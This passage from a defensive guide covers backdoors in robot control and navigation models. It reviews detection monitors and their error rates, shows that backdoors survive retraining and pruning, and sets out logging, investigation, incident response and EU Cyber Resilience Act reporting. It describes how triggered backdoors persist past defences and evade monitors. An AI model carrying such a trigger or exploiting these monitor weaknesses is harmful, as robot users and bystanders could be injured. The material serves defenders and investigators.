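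Bera needs access to the model's internal tokens, which a supplier may not provide. A red bottle cap that fit the scene was also harder to erase than a checkerboard. All the tests involved robot arms handling objects, including some arms on humanoid robots. On a patrol robot, a method that paints over unusual patches might paint over a person in unfamiliar clothing, so the site shouldn't feed the repaired image to a person detector.

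*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how tokens normally look and how they change from layer to layer, and raises an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. On simulated tasks it hadn't learned from, it detected 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three attacks, and raised false alarms on 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean runs. At the 8.6% rate, a robot making ten rounds a day would set off a false alarm almost daily.

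The 74% figure also depends on an earlier detection, because the monitor has to confirm one incident on a familiar task before it selects which change between layers to track. Without that layer check, it detected only 15% of the same runs.

Removing a backdoor by retraining on clean data is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on an industrial arm, the attack still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 runs. A filter that blanked suspicious parts of the background reduced this to 1 of 5, but it relies on the trigger being away from the objects that matter, and a patrol robot has no background it can safely ignore.

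Larger tests give mixed results. *BadVLA* (2025) reports attack success of up to 98% after retraining on new tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports averages of only 32–39% for the BadVLA attack. It also reports 79.8% on real robot tasks for a new attack that hides the backdoor in parts of the model that retraining barely changes. Pruning, which removes some of a network's neurons, also has limits. In *State Backdoor* (2026), an attack triggered by the robot's own state still succeeded more than 90% of the time after pruning.

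TMT's removal method did better in simulation, raising task success with the trigger present from almost zero to 92–96%. But it retrains the model on matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it is useful only after investigators have found the trigger.

#### Navigation models

There is much less evidence for navigation models. Huang and colleagues tested no defence in their TurtleBot3 study. The closest method comes from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, who worked with policies trained by reinforcement learning. They measure how far a policy's choices drift from those in clean runs:

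drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability that the policy assigns to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the average and spread of that probability in clean runs. In the video game Breakout, a backdoored policy scored 33 with the trigger present. The defence raised that score to 518, compared with 445 when neither the defence nor the trigger was present.

The researchers tested games and simulated agents, not patrol robots. When the drift persists, their method sometimes replaces the policy's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. A patrol robot that repeated a command from yesterday's round could walk into someone who wasn't there then. The method may also need recalibrating after each policy update, when a site most needs the check.

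Triggers that look ordinary are also a problem. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports that an earlier defence failed when the trigger was a missing tile in Breakout, which is normal in that game. An assessor can accept a backdoor detector as an extra alarm, but shouldn't lower the estimated collision risk because of it.

### What to log and which signs to look for

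A backdoor can leave a clear trace in movement records. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) compares the speed and turning rate of a real robot with and without the trigger. With it, the robot accelerated forward and almost never turned. The comparison covers only two runs, but it supports logging these values continuously. The site should also keep:

- the hashes of the models, map and settings in use;
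- the model's commands and the commands that reached the motors;
- position estimates, and detected people with their distances;
- stops, falls, near misses and manual interventions;
- logins, network connections and updates;
- camera and lidar data from just before and after each event.

If the detector misses a person, there may be no recorded event, so the site should also save a random sample of sensor data. Copies should go to storage that the robot's computer can't overwrite.

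Failures tied to one place or object deserve investigation. Suppose a yellow drum stands beside the route in 5% of rounds, and all four of the robot's unexplained swerves happen in those rounds. If the drum were irrelevant, the chance of this would be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. An investigator who had checked 200 objects for such a pattern should multiply by 200, which gives about 1 in 800. The drum probably matters, but perhaps only because its shiny surface confuses the depth cameras.

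Investigators can move the drum to an open test area and put a similar object in its old place. If the robot still fails at the old place, that suggests glare or a bad map. If it fails near the drum instead, and makes the same movement from different distances, a backdoor or adversarial input becomes more likely. Investigators can also replay the recorded data through the last accepted model. If only the new model swerves, the update is the likely cause, though the fault may still be accidental.

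Stronger signs of compromise include a weight file that changed without a scheduled update, an unknown login, or a robot log that doesn't match footage from a fixed camera. Failures with no location or object in common could still come from a backdoor. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger was the robot's own history of actions, and the attack worked in at least 9 of 10 trials in every scenario. Investigators should compare the robot's actions before each failure.

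### Responding to a suspected compromise

1. **Stop the robot safely.** Use a stop that works without the navigation computer. If the robot is on stairs, clear people from below before cutting power, unless waiting is more dangerous.
2. **Keep people away.** Close the route and lock out the motors. Leave the robot in place unless it blocks an escape route.
3. **Preserve the logs and weights.** Disconnect the robot from the network, but keep its computer on until a specialist has copied its memory. Copy the weights, maps, settings and logs before anyone updates or resets it. Save camera and network records from the site, and keep any suspicious object.
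4. **Check the rest of the fleet.** Pause every robot that shares the model, map or fleet server. A matching hash is no reassurance here, because it means that another robot has the same suspect model.
5. **Report the incident.** Tell the manufacturer and any authority that the law requires.
6. **Re-accept the robot.** Close the route of compromise, install a trusted version and repeat the affected tests. Recreate the incident with a dummy as well. If nobody can establish what the attacker changed, repeat the full acceptance.

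### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for products that connect to other devices or networks, a category that includes inspection robots. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duties also cover robots already on the market.

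Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describe the deadlines:

| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
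| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* makes clear that the reporting duty under the EU Cyber Resilience Act currently falls on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that "all entities" must report. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform that receives the reports. A refinery that only uses the robot has no reporting duty under the Act, but it may have one under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services.

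Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but national response teams can delay sharing a report with other countries on security grounds, as the European Commission explains. A site therefore shouldn't rely on its own authorities to tell it about a flaw, and can require a warning within 24 hours in the purchase contract.

An unexplained collision alone doesn't show that someone exploited a flaw. The manufacturer may need the site's logs to find out whether someone did, so the contract should also specify who can obtain them and how quickly.
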